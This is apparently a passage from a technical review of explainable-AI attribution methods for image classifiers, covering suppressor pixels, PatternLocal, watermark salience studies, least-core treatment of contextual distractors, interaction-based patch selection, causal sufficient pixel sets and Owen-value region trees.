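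A network that recognises a T by its outline has to compare pixels inside the T with pixels just outside it. The score counts any attribution to the outer pixels as an error. Some of the attributions that lower the score on smoothed noise may therefore be correct attributions to background pixels that the network used.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the suppressors before training. They applied five transformations, intended to reduce or remove the correlations between pixels, to 8 × 8 versions of the images. Averaged over all tasks and attribution methods, three of the transformations brought the scores on smoothed noise almost back to the level for white noise, though the gains varied between methods. This supports the view that correlated noise had caused the lower scores.

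However, the original background pixels can still affect the answer. In the two-pixel example, one could compute $x_1 - x_2$ before training and give the classifier only the result. A map of the new input would contain no suppressor, but only because the subtraction happens before the part of the system that the map explains.

### PatternLocal

The pattern method works for a linear classifier, which has the same weights for every image. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to other classifiers with a method called PatternLocal, which has three steps:

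1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the image in question. This gives a weight $w_i$ for each pixel or superpixel.
2. PatternLocal applies this linear model to the training images, which gives an approximate output $\tilde{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i$ for each of them. Training images that resemble the one in question count more.
3. The attribution of pixel $i$ is its covariance with this output, divided by the variance of the output plus a small constant $\lambda$ that keeps the result stable:

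$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

In the two-pixel example, the first step gives weights of 1 and −1. The background pixel doesn't vary with $x_1 - x_2$, so if all training images count equally, the third step reduces its attribution to zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the XAI-TRIS tasks, leaving out the multiplicative one. With fully connected networks, it clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and moved-or-rotated tasks, but the edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better in the moved-or-rotated task on smoothed noise. They also gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's error stayed about the same, as expected if it removes suppressors.

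The comparison gave PatternLocal an advantage, though. The researchers tuned each method's settings on validation images to make its maps match the known shapes as closely as possible. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none. This kind of tuning is impossible with real photographs, because nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative.

The results were less clear on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The table shows two error measures, both of which are lower for better maps. "Distance" measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of attribution that isn't on a lesion. The last two columns count only attributions above 0.9 on a scale where the highest is 1.

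| Method | Distance, whole map | Outside, whole map | Distance, top scores | Outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |

On whole maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the Laplace filter. Its top scores were closest to the lesions, but most of that attribution lay outside them. Integrated Gradients had a much smaller share outside, though that share varied greatly between scans. PatternLocal and LIME had to use superpixels here, many of which covered both healthy tissue and part of a lesion.

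PatternLocal also involves a trade-off between describing the classifier near one image and removing suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues present a proof, for a small XOR problem, that the suppressor gets exactly zero however narrow the neighbourhood of similar images is. But the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset. Among nearly identical images, the noise in different pixels is hardly correlated, so the correction disappears and the original LIME weights return. In the two-pixel example, if the signal and the noise are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the weight given to other images falls off along a bell curve of the same width, the background pixel still gets half as much attribution as the object, with the opposite sign.

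A covariance can also assign attribution to pixels that the classifier ignores. If a third pixel were an exact copy of $z$ but had a weight of zero, it would still vary with the output and would get a high attribution. PatternLocal could highlight an animal in the blind strip of the masked VGG for the same reason. It shows which pixels vary with the classifier's output, whether or not the output depends on them.

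The method also requires the same position to mean roughly the same thing in every training image. That assumption is reasonable for brain scans but not for ordinary photographs.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Synthetic shapes leave open what happens on photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark, a pale logo with some text, to 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset:

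- In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training images | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
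|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the networks trained on class-linked watermarks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so these networks had learned to use it. The networks trained on balanced watermarks did equally well on all three test sets.

An attribution map that reveals such shortcuts should highlight the watermark more for the first group of networks than for the second. Clark and colleagues measured the emphasis on the watermark by dividing the average attribution of its pixels by the average attribution of all pixels, so a value of 1 means the watermark is highlighted no more than the average pixel. They computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark. The table gives the averages for cat photographs with the watermark.

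| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (ignores the network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks had been class-linked or balanced explained at most 3%, so a user who saw the watermark highlighted could hardly tell whether the network had learned a shortcut.

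The new results weaken a well-known piece of evidence for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover that a classifier had relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. The watermark did indicate the class in that dataset, but the new results suggest that LRP might have highlighted it even if it had not.

The 3% figure comes from comparing only two of the three kinds of training. When the comparison includes networks that had never seen a watermark, training explains up to 33% of the variation. Those networks gave the watermark the *most* attribution, which may be faithful. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks, so the unfamiliar pattern evidently affected their scores. The maps therefore depend on the network, but not in a way that helps someone looking for shortcuts.

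Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. Many of the maps looked like the output of the Laplace filter. To find out whether edges or brightness mattered more, they retrained the networks with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. This changes the pixel values but not the picture or the strength of its edges. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark *less* attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients behaved similarly, except in networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

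The first three methods evidently responded more to the pixel values than to the edges, because their formulas multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline of zero. A pale watermark has values far from zero in the usual encoding but close to zero in the inverted one. Part of the result therefore comes from the familiar problem of choosing a baseline, and the similarity to an edge filter does not fully explain it.

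A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. All five methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter images, whether or not brightness had indicated the class in training.

These results may not apply to methods that remove parts of the image, such as occlusion and LIME, because all five methods tested are based on gradients or on passing signals back through the network. The researchers also tested only one type of convolutional network and used default settings, which further limits how far the results generalise.

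Second, they took the absolute value of every attribution. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" should give it a positive total for that class, while one that subtracts the watermark to see the animal underneath might give it large positive and negative attributions that nearly cancel out. Both look the same in absolute values, so signed totals might have distinguished the two kinds of training better. Comparing each network's score for the same photograph with and without the watermark would also help, because it directly measures how much the watermark affects that network's output.

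### Informative pixels and used pixels

If the networks trained on balanced watermarks did subtract the watermark, whether it was wrong to highlight it depends on what an attribution is supposed to mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two definitions of an important feature, one based on its influence on the model's decision and the other on its statistical relation to the class.

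Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class. They accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but don't think this is enough for the ways people use attributions. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue will assume it indicates disease. A scientist may look for new disease markers on an attribution map. Someone checking a hiring model may see a high attribution for sex and conclude the model discriminates, when it might be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. In each case, a highlighted suppressor would mislead the user.

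The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, including any suppressors it uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two kinds of Shapley value and argues that the right choice depends on the application. One example uses a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), it tested how well applicants could lower their predicted risk by changing the features each method ranked highly. The version that describes the model did better, and its proponents recommend it for most applications. *Epistemic values* objects that this approach separates the model from the population on which people use it.

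If faithfulness means reflecting what the classifier computed, the background pixel in the two-pixel example belongs on the map. Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1.4$, so the pixels are −0.4 and −1.4 and the score is 1. If a camera fault sets the background pixel to zero, the score becomes −0.4 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. A map that leaves this pixel blank would hide that risk from someone who wants to know when the classifier will fail.

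Haufe and colleagues question whether such a classifier "uses" the suppressor at all, because a change in lighting changes both pixels by the same amount and leaves the score the same. The camera fault, however, changes only one pixel. The two sides disagree partly because one is considering changes in the scene and the other is considering changes to a single pixel.

Requiring a statistical association is also a problem when pixels matter only in combination. In the XOR version of XAI-TRIS, the T and the L are each brighter than the background half of the time in both classes. No single pixel of either shape is associated with the class, so a strict version of the rule would exclude the shapes that define the class. Clark, Wilming and Haufe avoid this by also counting pixels that are linked to the class "by construction". One could instead count a pixel as informative if it helps predict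 the class once other pixels are known, but then the suppressor would qualify too.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) also points out that judging each feature alone misses such combinations. The paper calls a feature a suppressor if a causal path between the feature and the class contains a collider, which is a variable that two others on the path influence. The object's pixel is a collider, because both the lighting and the class influence it. A suppressor under this definition may also be informative by itself. Applying the definition requires knowing how the images were produced, which researchers know for tetrominoes on noise but rarely for photographs.

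Haufe is an author of the XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and watermark studies, so most of the experimental evidence here comes from one side of the dispute. The calculations are easy to check, however. The watermark result is a problem for both sides, because even someone who only wants attributions to describe the model would hope to see them differ more clearly between a network that relies on a watermark and one that doesn't.

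Adding the two pixels' attributions together removes some of the disagreement. With a mid-grey baseline, the object and background pixels get attributions of 0.4 and 0.6 in weak light ($\eta = -0.6$), and 1.6 and −0.6 in strong light ($\eta = 0.6$). The sum is 1 in both images, which is the part of the signal that depends on the class.

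## Pixels whose effect depends on which others are present

The same pixels can support a class when most of the image is hidden and oppose it when the rest is visible. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) produced this effect deliberately by training networks to distinguish dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to all the dog photographs, 30% of the cat photographs and none of the bird photographs. They then explained the "cat" logit for cat photographs that had the marker.

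The marker raised the cat logit when little of the cat was visible, perhaps because it ruled out a bird, and lowered the logit when much of the cat was visible, presumably because it suggested a dog.

### What an average hides

Let $v(T)$ be the cat logit when only the regions in the set $T$ are visible. Let $D$ be the marker and $C$ everything else in the image. The marker's effect in the context $T$ is

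$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T \cup D) - v(T)$$

Nagarajan and colleagues call $D$ a contextual distractor if adding it to the otherwise complete image lowers the logit, that is, if $\Delta_D(C)$ is negative. The predicted class may stay the same. A suppressor, by contrast, helps the classifier by cancelling noise.

Suppose an image consists of the marker and three other regions, and the marker has these average effects:

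| Other regions visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker's effect on the cat logit | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The Shapley value gives each context size the same weight, so the marker gets (1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.8) / 4 = +0.1. A map would show it as weak evidence for "cat", although the cat logit would be 0.8 higher without it.

Occlusion gives −0.8 because it removes only the marker from the complete image. It therefore detects every contextual distractor by definition, if one knows which region to cover. But it does not show that the marker supports the class in other contexts.

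### Allocations that underpay no group by much

The least core is another method from game theory for dividing a score. It treats the regions as players and any set of them as a coalition. An allocation gives each region $i$ a share $x_i$, and the shares add up to the score of the full image, $v(N)$. A coalition gets too little if its regions' shares add up to less than the score those regions produce by themselves.

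Often every allocation underpays some coalition. The least core consists of the allocations that make the largest underpayment, $\varepsilon$, as small as possible:

$$\min \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every coalition } S$$

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the smallest value it finds. The coalition of everything except the marker must receive at least $v(C) - \varepsilon^*$, which limits what is left for the marker:

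$$x(D) \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon^*$$

In the example, the limit is $-0.8 + \varepsilon^*$. The main theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues compares this limit with the Shapley value $\phi_D$ of the marker. Let $r_k$ be the marker's average effect when $k$ of the $m$ other regions are visible. Every allocation in the least core then satisfies

$$\phi_D - x(D) \ge \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}(r_k - r_m) - \varepsilon^*$$

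The theorem assumes average marginal monotonicity, meaning that $r_0 \ge r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_m$. The marker's average effect therefore never rises as more of the image becomes visible, and no term in the sum is negative. If the average of these terms exceeds $\varepsilon^*$, the Shapley value assigns the marker more credit than the least core does. The full theorem also covers averages that weight the context sizes differently.

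The four numbers in the example satisfy the assumption, but the theorem guarantees no gap for them. The marker alone is also a coalition. If a blank image scores 0, the marker alone scores 1.0 and must be assigned at least $1.0 - \varepsilon^*$. Together with the upper limit, this means $\varepsilon^*$ is at least 0.9. The average of the terms $r_k - r_m$ is also 0.9, so the guaranteed gap is at most zero. If each of the other regions adds 2 to the score, the least core assigns the marker exactly 0.1, the same as its Shapley value. The theorem likewise guarantees no gap whenever the effect declines linearly from a blank image to the complete one.

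The two methods can differ greatly when the harm appears suddenly. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful players and two distractors. The useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, plus a bonus of 60 if all four are present. The distractors contribute 5 each, but either one cancels the bonus. The score is 100 with only the useful players and 50 with all six. The table shows the Shapley values and three allocations from the least core.

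| Player | Shapley value | Least core, as the solver returned it | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful (6) | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful (8) | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful (12) | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful (14) | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

A distractor cancels the bonus only if it arrives after all four useful players and before the other distractor. This happens in one order out of 30. In the rest, the distractor adds 5, so its Shapley value is positive. All three least-core allocations give the two distractors a total of −20.

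Part of this difference comes from scoring the distractors separately. If the pair were scored as a single player, it would add 10 at four context sizes and −50 at the fifth, which gives a Shapley value of −2.

### Markers, flames and flags

For the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. For each network, they kept 100 cat photographs in which the marker helped in the contexts with the lowest cat logits and hurt in those with the highest. The table shows the average attribution of a marker patch for the images in which the marker covered at least 40% of some patch. The Banzhaf value is an average like the Shapley value, but it includes each of the other patches with probability one half, so nearly all its contexts show about half the image.

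| Network | Least core | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

The Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did on both networks. But the Banzhaf value removed most of the gap on the ResNet-50, which means that much of the gap there came from the choice of context sizes rather than from averaging itself. The researchers also raised the probability of including each patch from 0.2 to 0.8 and scored the whole marker as one player. The gap to the least core fell from 0.457 to −0.145 on the ResNet-50 and from 1.742 to −0.093 on the transformer. An average that favours nearly complete images can therefore give a distractor as little credit as the least core does.

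The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly. The 64 patches form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions, far too many for a linear program. Nagarajan and colleagues used 6,400 random coalitions, most with about half the patches, plus the blank and complete images. The proof relies on the coalition of everything except the marker, which such a sample almost certainly misses.

They then looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which annotators judged whether visual features belong to the main object. They found 354 regions for the ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer that lay outside the main object and raised the class logit in weak contexts but lowered it in strong ones. For comparison, they chose 200 random regions per network that also affected the logit but whose effect did not change sign in this way.

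| Network | Regions | Shapley value | Least core | Shapley value higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

In a photograph of a stove, adding the flames to a context that already showed much of the stove lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The flames had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core attribution of 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag had a Shapley value of 3.76 and a least-core attribution of 1.77.

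The least core still gave these distractors positive attributions, and on the ResNet-50 their average was higher than that of random regions. Someone who saw only the least-core map would take the flames as evidence for "stove". A large gap between the two maps is a better warning sign. But the researchers selected the distractors for their change of sign and excluded such regions from the comparison group, so the percentages don't show how often a gap in an ordinary photograph would indicate a distractor. Their plots of each region's effect against the logit of its context show the reversal directly.

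### Choosing among valid allocations

The three least-core allocations in the six-player example are all valid, since each leaves some coalition 30 short of its value and none shorter by more. But the solver's allocation gives the two identical distractors +5 and −25. The allocation with the smallest sum of squares treats the distractors alike, but gives every useful player 17.5, regardless of contribution. The nucleolus also minimizes the second-largest shortfall, then the third-largest, and so on, and it ranks all the players correctly in this example.

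The nucleolus is slow to compute. For games with 16 players, Kera and colleagues report that half of the runs failed to finish within an hour, and the others took about 36 minutes on average. They propose a smooth approximation, the entropic least core, which took about five seconds. It still requires scoring every coalition, which is feasible for 16 players but not for 64 patches.

Sampling coalitions reduces the computation but makes distractors harder to find. Kera and colleagues tested this on games with 10 or 14 players, using average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the players of the relevant kind ahead of the rest. With a tenth of the coalitions, the allocation with the smallest sum of squares scored 0.983 for useful players, but its score for distractors fell from 1.000 to 0.879. The image experiments sampled a far smaller fraction of coalitions.

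### Interactions in trained classifiers

The marker's effect changes because the network combines it with other patches. The interaction of two patches $i$ and $j$ can differ from one context $S$ to another. In each context, it is the amount by which the presence of $j$ changes the effect of $i$:

$$\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Pairs of pixels that interact strongly often lie on meaningful structures. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) cites an earlier study of face images in which such pairs clustered around parts of the face.

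Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, averaged this quantity separately for each context size. In convolutional networks and vision transformers, the averages were large when the context was very small or nearly complete, and much smaller in between. They attribute this to the number of possible contexts. Among $n$ patches, a pair has $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts of size $m$, a number that is largest for medium sizes, so the training signal for those interactions varies most.

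The averages may understate interactions in medium-sized contexts, because there are more of these contexts and so more chances for positive and negative values to cancel out. Still, the finding suggests that adding patches to a blank image and removing them from a complete one can reveal different interactions.

### Selecting patches by their joint effect

When patches interact, those with the highest individual attributions may not form the most informative group. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera illustrate this in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* with a function that adds up the distinct numbers in a list. The list 2, 2, 1 gives 3. Each 2 alone is worth more than the 1, but once one 2 is visible, the other adds nothing.

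Their 2024 method, MoXI, builds the group one patch at a time. It starts with a blank image, tries each remaining patch and keeps the one that raises the confidence most. If the set $S$ is already visible, MoXI picks the patch $b$ with the largest value of

$$\underbrace{f(\{b\}) - f(\emptyset)}_{\text{effect of } b \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{f(S \cup \{b\}) - f(S) - f(\{b\}) + f(\emptyset)}_{\text{interaction of } b \text{ with } S}$$

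where $f$ is the classifier's confidence in the class. The terms for $b$ alone cancel, so this is the same as maximising $f(S \cup \{b\})$. Ordering all 196 patches of a standard transformer takes at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the classifier. A second version starts with the complete image and removes the patch whose loss lowers the confidence most.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ViT-Tiny had classified correctly. They hid each patch by dropping its token. With 4% of each image visible, or about eight patches, the model's accuracy was 90% when the patches were selected using MoXI, 25% using Shapley values, 4% using attention rollout and 2% using Grad-CAM. Hiding 10% of the image in MoXI's removal order lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout.

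Like RISE on the silicon wafers, MoXI had an advantage because it chooses patches in nearly the same way as the tests. It also had a separate patch order for each test, while the other methods used one order for both. The results show that small groups of patches can determine the classification, and that picking patches with high individual attributions is a poor way to find these groups.

The two versions of MoXI also highlight different regions. For a photograph of a duck, the version that adds patches selected both the duck and the sea around it, while the other methods mostly highlighted the duck. The version that removes patches focused on the main object. Water may help the network recognise a duck from a few fragments but be unnecessary when the whole duck is visible.

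Choosing one patch at a time can fail when two patches help only in combination, because neither stands out until the other is visible. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) found in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* that MoXI also did poorly on large images. On tissue images, it ranked tumour pixels above other pixels only 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a random map. This score measures agreement with a pathologist's outlines, not faithfulness. MoXI may have scored low because a few patches are enough for a confident classification, after which the order of the rest means little.

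Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) object in *H-Sets* that MoXI works with whole patches and so misses how individual pixels interact. Their method looks for pairs of pixels with a large second derivative, which measures how changing one pixel alters the gradient of the other. In ReLU networks such as the edge score $|x_1 - x_2|$, second derivatives are zero almost everywhere even though the pixels interact, so H-Sets replaces the ReLUs with smooth curves. It then merges pairs into groups within segments from a separate segmentation network and scores each group.

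The segmentation accounts for some of the spatial coherence of the resulting maps. H-Sets also takes absolute values, so no group can have a negative score. It could highlight the red marker on a cat but couldn't show that the marker counts against "cat".

### The smallest set that is enough

Causal methods search for a minimal sufficient set of pixels rather than scoring pixels by their average effect. Such a set is enough for the classification, but would not be if any pixel were removed. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, base this idea on a formal theory of causation and note that one image can have several such explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

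Whether a set of pixels is enough to determine the label depends on what values the remaining pixels can take. Chockler and Halpern give an example with one special pixel and $2n$ others, each of which is 0 or 1. If none of the others is 0, the label is the value of the special pixel. Otherwise, the label is 0 if an even number of the others are 0, and 1 if the number is odd.

The special pixel therefore matters only when all the others are 1. This is one arrangement in $2^{2n-1}$ among the images where the special pixel and the label are both 0, or one in 512 if there are ten other pixels.

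An image in which the special pixel and exactly two of the others are 0 has the label 0. If an explanation must hold for any values of the remaining pixels, it has to include all $2n$ ordinary pixels and leave out the special one. If the method hides pixels by setting them to 1, the special pixel alone is enough, because it affects the label only when all the other pixels are 1. If the method hides pixels by setting them to 0, the smallest sufficient set is empty, because the all-0 image already has the label 0.

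ReX, a program by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, uses one fixed value for hidden pixels, so its explanations depend on that value too. An exact search would be intractable, so ReX finds an approximate answer:

1. It divides the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and two that are needed together get ½ each.
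3. It divides the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
4. It averages the results over 20 random starting divisions, which gives a map.
5. It reveals pixels in the order of this map until the classifier returns the original class.

The final set is always sufficient, because ReX checks it with the classifier, but it may not be minimal, because ReX never removes a pixel that has become unnecessary. On ImageNet, the sets covered an average of 3.3% of the image for a ResNet-50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer. For the same ResNet-50, revealing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM required 4.9% of the image, and using LIME's order required 6.5%.

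A minimal sufficient set contains just enough pixels to produce a classification when all others are hidden. In the marker experiment, the marker raised the cat logit when few other pixels were visible. A minimal sufficient set for "cat" could therefore include the marker, even though the marker lowers the logit in the complete photograph.

The deletion test is also less reliable for images with several sufficient sets. ReX found four separate explanations for a photograph of a starfish, and its map had a fairly poor deletion area of 0.32. Chockler and colleagues point out that the classifier's score stays high until the test has damaged all four. A map that highlighted only one of them and ranked the remaining pixels at random might do better, because the random removals would damage the other three sooner. Danese and colleagues likewise warn that removing one region at a time can make that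 region look unimportant when there is redundant evidence elsewhere.

### Different sets for different networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average pixel set ranged from about 5% of the image for the largest ConvNeXt (modern convolutional) and EVA (large vision transformer) networks to 25% for an Inception (older convolutional) network. Sets for wrong classifications were 2.6 percentage points larger.

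The sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap of two sets as twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas, so identical sets score 1. For images that the best network of each family classified correctly, the average overlap between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In a photograph of a seashell, a ResNet-152 needed only a few pixels, and they were in a different place from the pixels the other networks needed.

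Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But set size also depends on how well a network classifies images that are almost entirely masked. An Inception network might need a quarter of the image because the masking disrupts it, even if it relies on a much smaller area in the complete photograph. Repeating the comparison with other values for the hidden pixels would help distinguish between these explanations.

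The low overlap is also hard to interpret. Part of it comes from the difference in size. A set covering 5.4% of the image that lies entirely inside one covering 23% scores only 0.38. An image may also have several sufficient sets, and the study compared only the highest-ranked one for each network. Two networks could both recognize a bus from either its front or its back, and ReX might report the front for one and the back for the other. Running ReX twice on the same network with different random divisions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search.

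## Shapley values computed over a tree of image regions

Most methods that deal with interactions between pixels divide the image into square patches or rectangles, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. But the borders don't follow the image's contents, so one patch may contain half an ear and some sky. Other methods place the borders along structures in the image. Their attribution maps are spatially coherent by construction, so we can infer little about the classifier from coherence alone.

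### Why group pixels?

Grouping pixels reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values, which doubles with each added feature. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives the example of 50 features, which require 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, evaluations of the classifier. The number falls to thousands if the features are arranged in two groups of five subgroups, with five features in each subgroup, and a feature is combined only with whole groups from elsewhere. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one.

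Sampling random orders makes single-pixel Shapley values feasible to estimate, but the estimates are scattered. Suppose a network adds 1 to the logit as soon as any of the 100 pixels in a dog's ear is visible. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 0.01, but in any single order the first ear pixel revealed gets the whole 1 and the other 99 get 0. An estimate from 20 random orders therefore assigns all the credit to at most 20 pixels, scattered over the ear. If the ear is treated as one feature, it gets the correct total of 1 in every order.

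Zhou and colleagues also argue that exact Shapley values wrongly give almost nothing to a group of pixels that make each other redundant. This criticism applies to occlusion but not to Shapley values, which also count the orders in which a pixel is added before its neighbours. If adding any one of the ear's pixels never changed the score in any context, adding the whole ear pixel by pixel couldn't change it either. The reasons to group pixels are to reduce computation and noise.

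Before running the classifier, LIME divides the image into superpixels by colour and position, using a segmentation algorithm such as quickshift or SLIC. These superpixels stay fixed, so if one contains part of a bird and part of a branch, further evaluations cannot separate the two.

XRAI is more flexible. It segments the image at several scales, averages Integrated Gradients within each segment, and grows a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest average.

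The Partition Explainer in the SHAP package cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts the halves in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. But following the outline of a bird with straight cuts takes many steps, and each step requires more evaluations.

### Merging pixels by colour

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, combine this refinement with regions that follow the picture. Their method starts with every pixel as a separate region and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance:

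$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \mathrm{clr}^2 \cdot \mathrm{area} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{perimeter}}$$

All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term is the sum of the squared differences between the highest and lowest values in each of the three colour channels. The area term keeps the tree balanced by penalising large mergers, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes.

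Suppose merging two patches of sky would form a region of 400 pixels with a perimeter of 100 and a colour range of 0.1 in each channel. The distance between the patches is 3 × 0.1² × 400 × 10 = 120. If one patch contained a dark bird that raised the range to 0.5 in each channel, the distance would be 3,000. ShapBPT would therefore merge many other regions before it merged the bird with the sky.

The mergers end when the whole image is one region. They form a binary partition tree, a structure originally developed for image coding. Its root is the whole image, its leaves are single pixels, and every region in between consists of exactly two smaller regions.

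Rashid and colleagues tested the distance formula on 100 photographs, with 100 evaluations per image. They measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object's outline at the best threshold. Dropping the colour term lowered this overlap by 24%, and dropping the perimeter term by 4%. Colour therefore helps the maps follow outlines, but the researchers did not measure whether it makes the maps more faithful.

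ShapBPT needs regions that divide cleanly into smaller ones, so a modern segmentation network can't simply replace the colour formula. The masks from Segment Anything, for example, can overlap and don't form a hierarchy.

### Four regions worked by hand

ShapBPT assigns scores with the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It is a Shapley value restricted to orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. For a pixel $i$ in region $T_1$, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two parts of $T$, it follows the recursive formula

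$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1)$$

Here $Q$ is the part of the image that is already visible. The formula averages two cases, one with the sibling region $T_2$ hidden and one with it visible. When a region $T$ is not split further, the method divides its effect, $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$, equally among its pixels.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. The head adds 4 to the dog logit and the body adds 2. The network adds another 6 if the head, body and grass are all visible, so the full image scores 12. The tree's first split separates the dog (head and body) from the background (grass and sky).

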